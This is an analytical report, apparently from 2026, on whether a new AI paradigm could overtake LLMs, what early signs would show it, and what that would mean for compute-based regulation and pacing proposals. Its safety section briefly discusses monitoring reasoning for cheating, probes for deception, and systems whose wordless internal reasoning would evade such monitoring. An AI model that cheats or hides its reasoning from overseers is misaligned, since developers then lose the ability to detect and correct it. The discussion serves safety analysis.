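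### Small recursive models

A recursive model applies the same small network many times to improve its own answer, so it can do a lot of computation with very few parameters. The best-known example is the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and two layers. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it starts with an initial answer and a set of internal notes. It revises the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the whole process up to 16 times.

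*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports testing its recursive model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples of colored grids. The model scored 45% on the first version and 8% on the harder second version, higher than most LLMs of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leading LLMs of 2026 score far higher on both. The best recursive model in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reached 59.5% and 11.7% with two attempts per puzzle.

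Comparing a recursive model with an LLM is somewhat unfair to both. The LLM has thousands of times as many parameters and much more training, but the recursive model has trained specifically on this kind of puzzle and can't do anything else. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) points out that the recursive model also learns a separate label for each puzzle and relies on many altered copies of the training examples.

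A better test compares the recursive models with an ordinary network trained on the same puzzles. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, they clearly beat such a network on Sudoku and mazes, but the ordinary network was already competitive on the first version of ARC-AGI. Repetition therefore seems to help most with problems that need a long chain of similar steps. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites analyses that also credit repetition for most of the success of the Tiny Recursive Model's predecessor, which had a more elaborate structure modeled on the brain.

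*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found the same strength in a toy task that requires tracking a changing state. The models were trained on problems with 2 to 10 steps. An ordinary Transformer solved 28.1% of problems with 11 to 19 steps but none with 20 to 40, while a recurrent model solved 35.1% of the longest group. The two models didn't use equal compute, since this recurrent model was larger than the compute-matched version, but making the Transformer deeper didn't produce a similar gain.

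The idea may carry over to language, but the gain there looks small. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compares a recurrent Transformer with an ordinary one twice as deep, at equal training compute. With more training, the ordinary model's lead shrank from 0.014 to 0.001 bits per byte, another measure of how badly a model predicts text. The recurrent model had seen only half as much distinct text, so the design may save data. An LLM developer could adopt it without changing anything else about how the model learns.

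### World models

A world model learns to predict what will happen next in its surroundings, often from video. In JEPA, the version that Yann LeCun favors, the network predicts an abstract summary of the next scene instead of every pixel, so it can leave out details that nobody could predict. A robot or other agent could use the model to predict the results of its possible actions and choose the best one.

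LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build such systems at a start-up, AMI Labs. He described LLMs as a dead end at a conference in July 2026, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding. It adds that papers from LeCun's circle in May supported the idea of predicting summaries but showed that current models are brittle. In September an AMI vice president said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

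World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, announced its Atlas model on September 1. Atlas can generate up to a minute of video in which the viewer controls the camera, and can reconstruct a real scene in three dimensions from a few photographs. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model outperforms the best specialized models at such reconstruction and improves with more training compute. But Atlas is itself a Transformer that uses diffusion to generate what comes next. It applies familiar methods to images and space, so its success would not show that the Transformer is being replaced.

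There is no fair comparison between world models and LLMs, because they do different jobs. A fair test would need a task both can attempt, such as controlling a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, with equal compute and experience. Some researchers have changed fields anyway. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes one, Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end.

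### Learning from experience

LLM developers apply reinforcement learning to models that have already learned from human text. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, wants to skip the learning from human text.

Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, a European record for a first funding round, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026, *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能*). In September it added six senior people, four of them from DeepMind. It will train what it calls superlearners on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, rented from Google, according to Adshead (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

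The best evidence for Silver's approach is still AlphaGo Zero's success without human games. Nobody has published a similar comparison for general intellectual work, and one would be hard to design because most tests assume the system can already use language.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, puts more emphasis on continual learning. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, whereas a continual learner would keep changing its parameters as it worked. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start his own laboratory. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton wants an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

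Sutton co-founded the new company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton estimates that LLMs amount to about a quarter of intelligence and says that forgetting is "totally curable". The cure would build on continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful neurons. He and his colleagues designed it for a related problem, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new after long training. They have shown that it helps small networks, but not that it would let a large system learn on the job for years.

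Silver's and Sutton's projects are closest to what Byrnes expects, because neither relies on imitating people. But nothing in the public descriptions of both companies suggests that either has found the kind of brain algorithm he has in mind.

These companies are also a small test of Christiano's claim that investors back a new method before it overtakes the old one. Investors have backed them without waiting for a product, but with far less than the significant fraction of the incumbent's funding that Christiano expected. AMI and Ineffable have raised about $2.1 billion between them, a seventh of what Anthropic agreed to pay in a single year to rent data centers from SpaceX's AI business. If the brain-based estimates of training compute are right, this is still plenty, since Ineffable's $1.1 billion alone would pay for more than 1,000 training runs on the scale of a human lifetime. Outsiders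 have learned very little from the investment, because a company with that much in the bank doesn't need to show results for years.

### Brain-inspired designs

Spiking networks copy the way biological neurons communicate. Each artificial neuron sends only an occasional short pulse, so a chip designed for these networks could run them on very little energy.

Researchers have built spiking language models by adding pulses to RWKV, a recurrent design. Until October 2026, nobody had worked out how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data when training one from scratch, according to "Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models". The field is therefore about where ordinary language models were by 2020. Spiking models are also designed to save energy, which FLOP counts don't measure. A fair comparison would measure the energy each method needs for equally good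 answers, with the spiking model on a chip built for it and the Transformer on a GPU.

These models copy the brain's signals but still learn to predict text, so despite the name, they are not brain-like in the way that Byrnes means.

### Behind, level or ahead

| Challenger | What it changes | Position | Measure | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | Architecture | Slightly ahead of a 2023-style Transformer | Loss at equal compute | Up to 8.5×10²² FLOP |
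| Hybrids | Architecture | Roughly level, cheaper on long texts | Commercial use; no fair comparison at frontier scale | Large commercial models |
| Diffusion, plenty of text | Architecture and training exercise | Behind by 3 to 13 times | Compute for equal loss | 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Diffusion, scarce text | Architecture and training exercise | Ahead with usual settings, about level with better ones | Loss after many passes | 100 million tokens |
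| Mercury 3 | Architecture and training exercise | Ahead of small, fast LLMs | Benchmarks and speed, measured by its developer | Training compute unpublished |
| Recursive models | Architecture | Ahead on Sudoku and mazes, close on ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy against an ordinary network with the same puzzles | Millions of parameters |
| Spiking models | Architecture | Unknown | No fair comparison of energy for equal quality | Small models |
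| JEPA world models | Way of learning | Unknown | No fair comparison | Research models |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Way of learning | Unknown outside games | No fair comparison | Unpublished |
| Oak Lab | Way of learning | Unknown | No fair comparison | Small networks |

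## What early signs would show that a challenger is about to overtake?

A challenger's current position is a poor guide to when it will overtake LLMs, because it doesn't show how fast the challenger is improving. A method that is 200 times behind may be catching up quickly. The six signs below would be more useful. They are listed from most to least informative, starting with measurements that anyone with enough chips can repeat and ending with the behavior of researchers and investors, which usually has several possible explanations.

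### A steeper slope than a well-tuned incumbent

The strongest early sign would be a compute-equivalent gain that grows with scale. To test for this, researchers train both methods at several compute budgets, the largest at least 1,000 times the smallest. They tune each method again at every budget and compare only finished models. The result counts if the gain rises with each larger budget and a curve fitted to the smaller runs correctly predicts the outcome of a larger run.

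Slopes have misled the whole field before. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves that led to advice on model size and training text, which researchers corrected in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the error to small models, parameters that Kaplan's team did not count, and a warm-up period that was the same length at every scale.

Most published slopes still come from small models. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found that only 13 of the 51 papers it surveyed on fitting scaling curves involved training a model above 2 billion parameters. The ranking of architectures can also change within the range that researchers test. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one depended on the scale. According to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), the ordinary Transformer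 scaled best overall, though some rivals beat it at particular sizes.

### Gains that shrank or disappeared

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 reported improvements to the Transformer in one codebase and found that most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly small changes, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase. To rule out mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

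Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained a baseline and 19 modified versions, each with 1.2 billion parameters, on the same 23 billion tokens. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that two versions clearly beat the baseline and five were clearly worse. One of the two winners failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Loss sometimes predicted benchmark scores poorly. One version's loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but it scored 16 percentage points lower on a set of 12 benchmarks. They didn't tune the training settings for each change, so they may have missed some real gains.

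Optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's parameters at each training step, have a similar record. AdamW has long been the standard. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives, many of which had reported speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. Adjusting one setting in a widely used AdamW recipe made it up to twice as fast, which would account for many of those claims. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

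But bad tuning can also make a real gain seem to vanish. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, worked out how the best settings change with model size. Muon, a newer optimizer, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with the right settings, but its advantage quickly disappeared with the wrong ones. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) also found a constant gain, with AdamW needing 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and the two having nearly identical scaling slopes.

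Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a variant of Muon that at first appeared to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.52. That factor fell to 1.03 once Xin had tuned both versions. The small remaining advantage in loss grew by about 40% as the models became eight times larger, a possible sign that the gain increases with scale. However, the largest model had only 15 million active parameters, and Xin ran each setting only once at the two larger sizes.

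Comparing methods by training steps or data instead of time can also make a method look better than it is. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won all 20 comparisons at equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models at equal training time, because the basic Muon code took up more than half of that time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the extra time partly or fully cancelled Muon's advantage in models of up to 15 billion parameters. Better code might fix this slowdown.

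### An example: five times better at 10²⁰ FLOP

Suppose a paper reports that a new method trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches an LLM trained with five times as much. (The paper is invented.) The sensible next step is to tune the LLM at the same budget as carefully as the inventors tuned their own method. If the gain drops to 1.1, the matter is probably closed. If it stays at 5, it could still do any of three things at larger scales:

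| Training compute (FLOP) | Vanishing gain | Constant gain | Growing gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10²⁰ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10²² | 1.25 | 5 | 20 |
| 10²⁷ | 1/26 | 5 | 640 |

If the new method's gain stays constant as compute grows, then at 10²⁷ FLOP it is worth about seven months of normal progress, at Redwood Research's rate of 16-fold a year. If the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, it is worth 2.3 years. If it halves instead, the new method is behind by a factor of 26.

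One more run at 10²¹ FLOP would not show whether the gain is growing or constant. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can change the estimated compute by 40%, so suppose each measured gain could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The ratio between two measured gains could then be wrong by a factor of 2.25 (1.5²). Between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, a growing gain rises fourfold, but researchers might measure a ratio anywhere from 1.8 to 9. That overlaps with the range they might measure for a constant gain, 0.44 to 2.25. Between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, the growing gain rises eightfold and they would measure a ratio of at least 3.6. The ranges no longer overlap, so the test needs to span about three orders of magnitude of compute.

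The researchers should therefore train the new method at 10¹⁹, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, and the LLM at enough budgets to find where it matches the new method. Most of the money goes to the LLM. At the chip rental prices given earlier, the new method's largest run costs roughly $4,000 to $9,000, while confirming a 20-fold gain takes an LLM run of 2×10²³ FLOP, which costs about $75,000 to $175,000. As a last check, the researchers could publish a prediction for a run at 10²³ FLOP before doing it. Even if the prediction comes true, the largest LLM runs are still 10,000 times bigger than that.

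### Much less data for the same skill

People learn language from far fewer words than LLMs do, so a method that needed similarly little data would probably differ from LLMs in an important way. The relevant measure is how much experience a system needs to reach a fixed level of skill, including everything it learned beforehand. A tenfold reduction on one task might come from tuning, but a hundredfold reduction on many unrelated tasks, with hidden test questions, would be much stronger evidence of an important difference.

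Earlier learning is easy to overlook. People often say that a teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that these hours come after roughly two decades of learning about the world.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the predecessor of the Tiny Recursive Model, shows another way such a claim can mislead. Sapient, a Singapore company, published it in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters, which Sapient split between a slow planning module and a fast working module, based on the brain. It scored 41% on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles after training on only about 1,000 tasks, which made it look thousands of times more efficient than an LLM.

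*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzles, reports a score of 32% on hidden puzzles, still impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder second version. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points, even though ARC Prize hadn't tuned the Transformer. Much of the performance came from letting the model revise its answers, with one round of revision adding 13 points.

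The small amount of training data was also misleading. HRM trained on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, in up to 1,000 altered copies. This is fair because the model never saw the answers, but it can't attempt a puzzle whose label was missing from its training. When ARC Prize trained it on the test puzzles' examples alone, it still scored 31%, so training on other puzzles had helped little.

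The July 2025 essay *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, published before the analysis came out, used HRM to argue that there was about a 75% chance that a much smaller model of a new kind would match GPT-4's language ability by February 2026. A prediction market put the chance at 12% and later 9%. One commenter noted that AlphaZero has about as many parameters as HRM, so small size is unremarkable in a system that does one thing.

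### A task that LLMs fail at every scale

If a challenger succeeds at a task that LLMs fail at with any amount of compute, its advantage can't be measured as a compute-equivalent gain. Researchers can look for such tasks by plotting LLMs' success rate against training compute and thinking time. A success rate that stays at zero would be an early sign of overtaking if developers had also trained LLMs on the task directly and a challenger could do it with modest compute.

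By late 2026, few such tasks remain whose answers a computer can check. Byrnes's example, building a company to a billion dollars in yearly revenue, takes too long to be a routine test. A more practical test might be to put the system in a simulated world with unfamiliar laws of nature for several weeks and see whether it develops useful concepts of its own.

A challenger's scores on long projects can stay flat while it improves, since a system that gets 95% of steps right still fails almost every 100-step project. Narrow programs regularly beat LLMs at particular tasks without threatening to replace them, so the challenger should succeed at several unrelated tasks. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes warns that an AI that keeps learning might fail a test and work out the answer later. Testers would have to give it time to learn and measure how fast it improves.

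### Large gains per researcher-month

A method close to a breakthrough might improve very quickly for the amount of work put into it. Suppose tripling the efficiency of LLMs takes 3,000 researchers a year (36,000 researcher-months), while tripling a challenger's takes ten researchers two months (20 researcher-months). That difference may not mean the challenger is about to overtake, because neglected methods often have easy improvements left. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) raised HRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku from 54.5% to 96.9% about seven months after Sapient published the model, but the improved version was still a puzzle solver.

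Rapid gains are more convincing if they continue as the challenger nears the incumbent, when the easy improvements should be running out. AI agents make this sign harder to interpret, because ten people with 10,000 agents are no longer a small team. Any measure of the team's size should include the compute that its agents use.

### Adoption inside leading laboratories

Leading laboratories can test a method at scales that outsiders can't afford, so their choices are evidence of whether it works. The clearest evidence would be a company using the method in its largest training run, where a mistake costs the most. In September 2025 Wen and colleagues named one notable model trained with Muon, Kimi K2. By June 2026, *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) listed two more, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. The decisions to train these models with Muon are better evidence that it works at scale than any of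 the small experiments, though they don't show how large the gain is.

Adoption comes late, however, and companies often keep it secret. They may also choose a method because it is cheaper to run, as with many hybrids, or later drop it, as MiniMax did.

### Secrecy, job changes and money

Outsiders can watch whether researchers on a topic stop publishing, where they move and who rents them chips. Any one of these signs is weak evidence. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence attracted famous researchers and about $2.1 billion without showing a method that beats LLMs, and companies keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons. A combination would be more worrying, such as a group that had published steadily, stopped just after a promising result and then rented 100 times as many chips as before.

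A lack of publications may be more informative than a dramatic paper. A commenter on the July 2025 essay argued that HRM's inventors probably wouldn't have published if they had seen a way to reach GPT-4's level in six months.

### Which signs would appear before a leapfrog?

If Byrnes is right that the next paradigm will stay obscure until shortly before superintelligence, most of these signs would be missing. Its developers would need little money and might hardly use the early versions themselves. Comparing slopes would be difficult because a method that doesn't imitate text may have no loss in common with LLMs.

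Fast learning from little data is the most likely early sign. Byrnes thinks AGI will come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results openly, and he accepts that an early version might make money in robotics. The evidence could therefore be public for years. But it would look much like HRM, a small brain-inspired network with a striking score on a narrow task, so people who remembered HRM might dismiss it.

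Success at something LLMs can't do would come later, at the start of the final stage, when Byrnes expects at most 30 person-years of work to remain. ARC Prize published its analysis about ten weeks after the HRM paper. A check that took as long would be fast enough if the final stage lasted two years and the team published its result, but far too slow if the method became impressive and superhuman during the same training run. The rapid gains per researcher-month would also come in this stage, and perhaps only the team would know about them.

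Even developers might misjudge some of their own methods partway through training. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes training very large networks with unusually big updates, and predicts that they would perform poorly until near the end of training and then generalize very well. Nobody has shown that this works at scale. A developer who judged such a run halfway through would probably stop it. Wen and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with ordinary optimizers, whose ranking can change several times before training ends. Small runs would still reveal a method that improves late if researchers let them finish.

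If Greenblatt is right that someone will first build an inefficient version on a large cluster, there would be more warning. That version would come more than a year before the efficient one, and a large company would see how fast it was improving and have to set aside chips for it. The absence of signs is therefore some evidence against an imminent takeover by a method of the kind Greenblatt or Christiano expects, but hardly any against Byrnes's scenario, in which there would be no signs. To estimate the chance of that scenario, outsiders have little except base rates, such as Alexander's one-in-four chance of a major new paradigm within three to five years.

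### Would the signs have worked in 2012 and 2017?

| Sign | Neural networks before the 2012 ImageNet contest | Transformer before its publication in June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper slope | No comparison on a large set of photographs | Measurable, but not yet measured |
| Less data | No, a shortage of labeled examples held them back | No clear sign |
| Task the incumbent fails | No, older methods were only less accurate | No |
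| Gains per researcher-month | Yes, in speech from 2010 | Perhaps visible inside Google |
| Adoption | Yes, in speech from 2011 | Only of attention, its main ingredient |
| Secrecy, job changes and money | No clear sign | No clear sign |

People who followed only image recognition had almost no warning of AlexNet. The best clue was the success of neural networks in speech recognition a year earlier, but a forecaster would have had to guess that the same approach would work on photographs. A direct test would have needed few resources, but no earlier entrant in the ImageNet competition had tried one.

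Researchers could also have measured the Transformer's steeper slope early on. Byrnes mentions a well-known paper that plotted its curve beside the LSTM's, but that paper came out in 2020, three years after the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues later measured the slope in tiny models. The larger of their two comparisons needs a Transformer run of about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP and an LSTM run of about 9×10¹⁷. On the eight GPUs that trained the small Transformer of 2017, those runs would take roughly seven minutes and three hours, not counting tuning. Covering three orders of magnitude would have taken longer, but Google had already used 200 times as much compute on its LSTM translation system as that LSTM run would have needed.

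## What does the answer change in AI strategy?

Signs that a new paradigm is about to overtake LLMs are useful only if somebody still has time to act on them. A plan that works with several years of warning may be worthless with two months, so how far ahead of or behind LLMs the paradigm starts affects which preparations are worth making now.

### Warning time in three cases

| Case | What outsiders could observe | What governments could do | What laboratories could do |
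|---|---|---|---|
| Years of visible weakness | Published comparisons, weak products, rising investment | Pass new laws, negotiate with other countries | Study early versions and design safety methods for them |
| Behind for months, or two years at most | Perhaps one striking result | Use powers they already have | Adapt existing safety methods, delay the largest runs |
| Ahead when it first appears | Nothing until it works | Carry out plans made earlier | Rely on precautions already in place |

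New laws are slow to take effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. If a challenger caught up within two years, there would be no time for legislation like that, but governments could still take simpler measures. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that the US government could slow its companies down today with almost no preparation. For example, it could order them to spend all their computing power on serving customers, but it would need to know which companies to give the order to.

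In the second case, a lot depends on who gets the warning. A large company could watch a new method overtake LLMs during two weeks of internal tests while outsiders knew nothing. Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading company give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic has begun to do so. These evaluators could learn of such tests almost as soon as the developers did, if they examined unusual side projects as well as the next LLM. They would not detect a new method developed by a small group elsewhere.

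In the third case, the developers face a dilemma about secrecy. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that if others learn how the new AI works, they will copy it and the takeoff will be even faster. But if the developers keep it secret, outside researchers can't assess the risk or help to reduce it.

### Rules based on training compute

Rules that depend on training compute suit LLMs well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track. Scaling laws also give regulators a rough idea of what a run will produce, and the burden falls on a few rich companies. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties.

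*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, proposes a much stricter treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. The table applies both sets of rules to the training estimates given earlier, assuming each H100 performs 10²¹ FLOP per month.

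| Training run | FLOP | EU threshold | MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2×10²² | Below | Needs approval | 5 weeks |
| Greenblatt's figure | 3×10²³ | Below | Needs approval | 19 months |
| Brain-based lifetime estimate | 10²⁴ | Below | At the limit | 5 years |
| Byrnes's method, 1,000 times less efficient | 2×10²⁵ | Above | Banned | 100 years |

If Greenblatt is right that somebody will first build an inefficient version on a large cluster, both sets of rules would apply to it more than a year before an efficient version existed. If Byrnes is right, the EU threshold is irrelevant, and even the MIRI draft has a gap, because a group could break its approval rule by training for five weeks on chips it was allowed to own. If the group doubled the method's efficiency, it wouldn't even need approval. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organizations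 will be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known, so he thinks knowing where the large data centers are and what code they run would help governments only slightly.

The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model because of its capabilities, regardless of compute. Caputo doubts that this would work well if many companies were pursuing different methods, because regulators have probably relied on knowing the few companies that matter. The law's wording could also cause trouble, because it counts the cumulative compute used to train a "model", and a system that learns continually never finishes training.

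Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms, partly through interviews and protection for whistleblowers. That would close the gap in principle, but Byrnes considers rules against small public experiments with toy models too unlikely to be worth discussing. Scher and colleagues concede that new development methods could weaken their agreement.

### Caps, pauses and the jump afterwards

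Some people think that limits on training could make a change of paradigm more dangerous. The 2023 essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs this view from statements by OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that many there favored short timelines partly because of "less of a compute overhang". The argument has three steps:

1. A cap limits the size of training runs, but companies keep buying chips.
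2. Researchers keep looking for better methods in small experiments.
3. When the cap ends or somebody breaks it, one run can use all the accumulated chips.

The essay adds that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can then study powerful systems directly. One commenter guessed that a six-month pause would shorten the later period by about three months. By that estimate, a pause would do more harm than good if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now, and another commenter estimated that it is worth ten. But this assumes that researchers will have time to study powerful systems during takeoff. If a new paradigm went from obscure to superintelligent in a few weeks, they would have almost none, and the earlier months would be worth more.

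Another objection is that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. A government can also limit both chips and training, which removes the first step. One commenter thought limiting chips would be easier than controlling software, since chip production depends on a fragile supply chain in several countries.

Forethought argues instead that a cap on training runs would also slow progress in algorithms if most of that progress has come from improvements whose benefit grows with compute, because the best algorithms would then look unimpressive in small runs. The MIRI draft justifies restricting research partly on the grounds that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. Forethought thinks progress under a cap would be slower than that, so the cap would work better than people expect and the research restrictions would be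 less necessary.

However, the same reasoning makes the end of a compute cap more dangerous. If a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP ended and a company trained the hypothetical challenger from the earlier example with 10²⁷ FLOP, the challenger's advantage would rise from 1.2-fold to 75-fold. If the stock of chips had also grown 2.5-fold a year for three years, the company could use 16 times that much compute, and the advantage would be about 390-fold.

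This is a good reason to raise a cap slowly. In the same example, each doubling of compute would triple the challenger's effective compute, which equals about five months of normal progress at Redwood Research's rate. Developers and regulators could stop after any step. Neither the cap nor raising it slowly would do much about a method that needs only 10²² FLOP, and the accumulated chips would let the method's owner run many more copies.

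The opposite policy is to let training runs grow while slowing research on algorithms. Forethought says the scenario *AI 2040* includes a version of this policy, with the largest runs growing from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² FLOP in 2035. Forethought expects this policy to be difficult because scale-dependent methods get easier to find as compute grows.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing means giving companies time to make their models safe, without halting training or technical progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast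 AI can improve itself, and pacing in general. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the delay is modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

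Both estimates assume steady progress. If a challenger were far ahead, its developers would have to go back to much weaker LLMs during the waiting period, so the rule would require a bigger sacrifice and slow them down more. But the rule restricts only what they do with the finished model. If Byrnes is right that people could reach superintelligence with a little more work, or within the same training run, the waiting period might start too late.

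Other proposals limit inputs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping research on capabilities at 15% of a company's chips, with auditors verifying how the chips are used. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The cap would do little to stop a method that doesn't need much compute, because OpenAI could do around 250 lifetime-scale runs a month with 15% of the chips it had at the end of 2025. A company that broke the rule could also scale up suddenly with the chips it had moved to serving customers.

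Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity (how badly a model predicts text). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining as a weakness of the proposal. A learner that doesn't predict text may have no perplexity to limit.

Rules based on measured capabilities would cover more kinds of AI. One option from Lifland and colleagues is a limit on risk that independent assessors would enforce. The limit could apply to any design, but someone would have to know the system existed and be able to judge it before it became dangerous.

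### Which safety research would carry over?

Evaluations should carry over best, because a test of whether an AI can break into a computer doesn't depend on how the AI works. A system that keeps learning would still be harder to test, and LLMs already pose a milder version of this problem. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when given more computing power per task than they ever had in training, which makes their dangerous abilities much harder to measure.

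Whether developers can monitor a system's written reasoning depends more on its design. They can read a reasoning model's intermediate steps for signs that it is cheating. This should also work for a hybrid with recurrent layers, as long as it still reasons in text. The small recursive models described earlier revise internal notes made of numbers, which people can't read directly. A brain-like learner might also do most of its thinking without words.

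Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, would carry over in part to a new paradigm. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property such as deception from the internal signals of almost any neural network. But they need examples already labeled for that property, which might be hard to get for an unfamiliar system. Detailed findings about how attention works would be useless for a network without attention.

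Methods for training an AI to behave well may carry over worst to a new paradigm. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when the 2023 essay quoted him, pointed out that LLMs start with a great deal of knowledge about what people value. A few years earlier, he had expected AGI to come from agents trained from scratch in games, with simple goals such as winning. Developers would have had to teach those agents about human society as well as give them better goals. A new paradigm that didn't imitate text could bring that problem back.

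The 2023 essay also describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers make the next one safe. The plan works best if the steps between generations are small. Byrnes thinks it would fail for the next paradigm, because by the time its AIs could do useful safety research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for them.

### Preparing for a method nobody has found

Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The same objection applies to safety research on a paradigm that barely exists. Byrnes answers that the period when strong examples exist may be too short for researchers to start from nothing. If the next paradigm resembles the brain, they can study the brain now, and they can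 design secure test environments before they have a dangerous system to test.

Byrnes also worries that campaigns against AI help researchers who are trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful. Most of these campaigns criticize LLMs, and those researchers can agree with the criticism. He says almost everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous kind of research already describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks they are mostly sincere. A method that is easier to control at small scale may be a real improvement, but funders and regulators would have to ask what it could do at a much larger scale.

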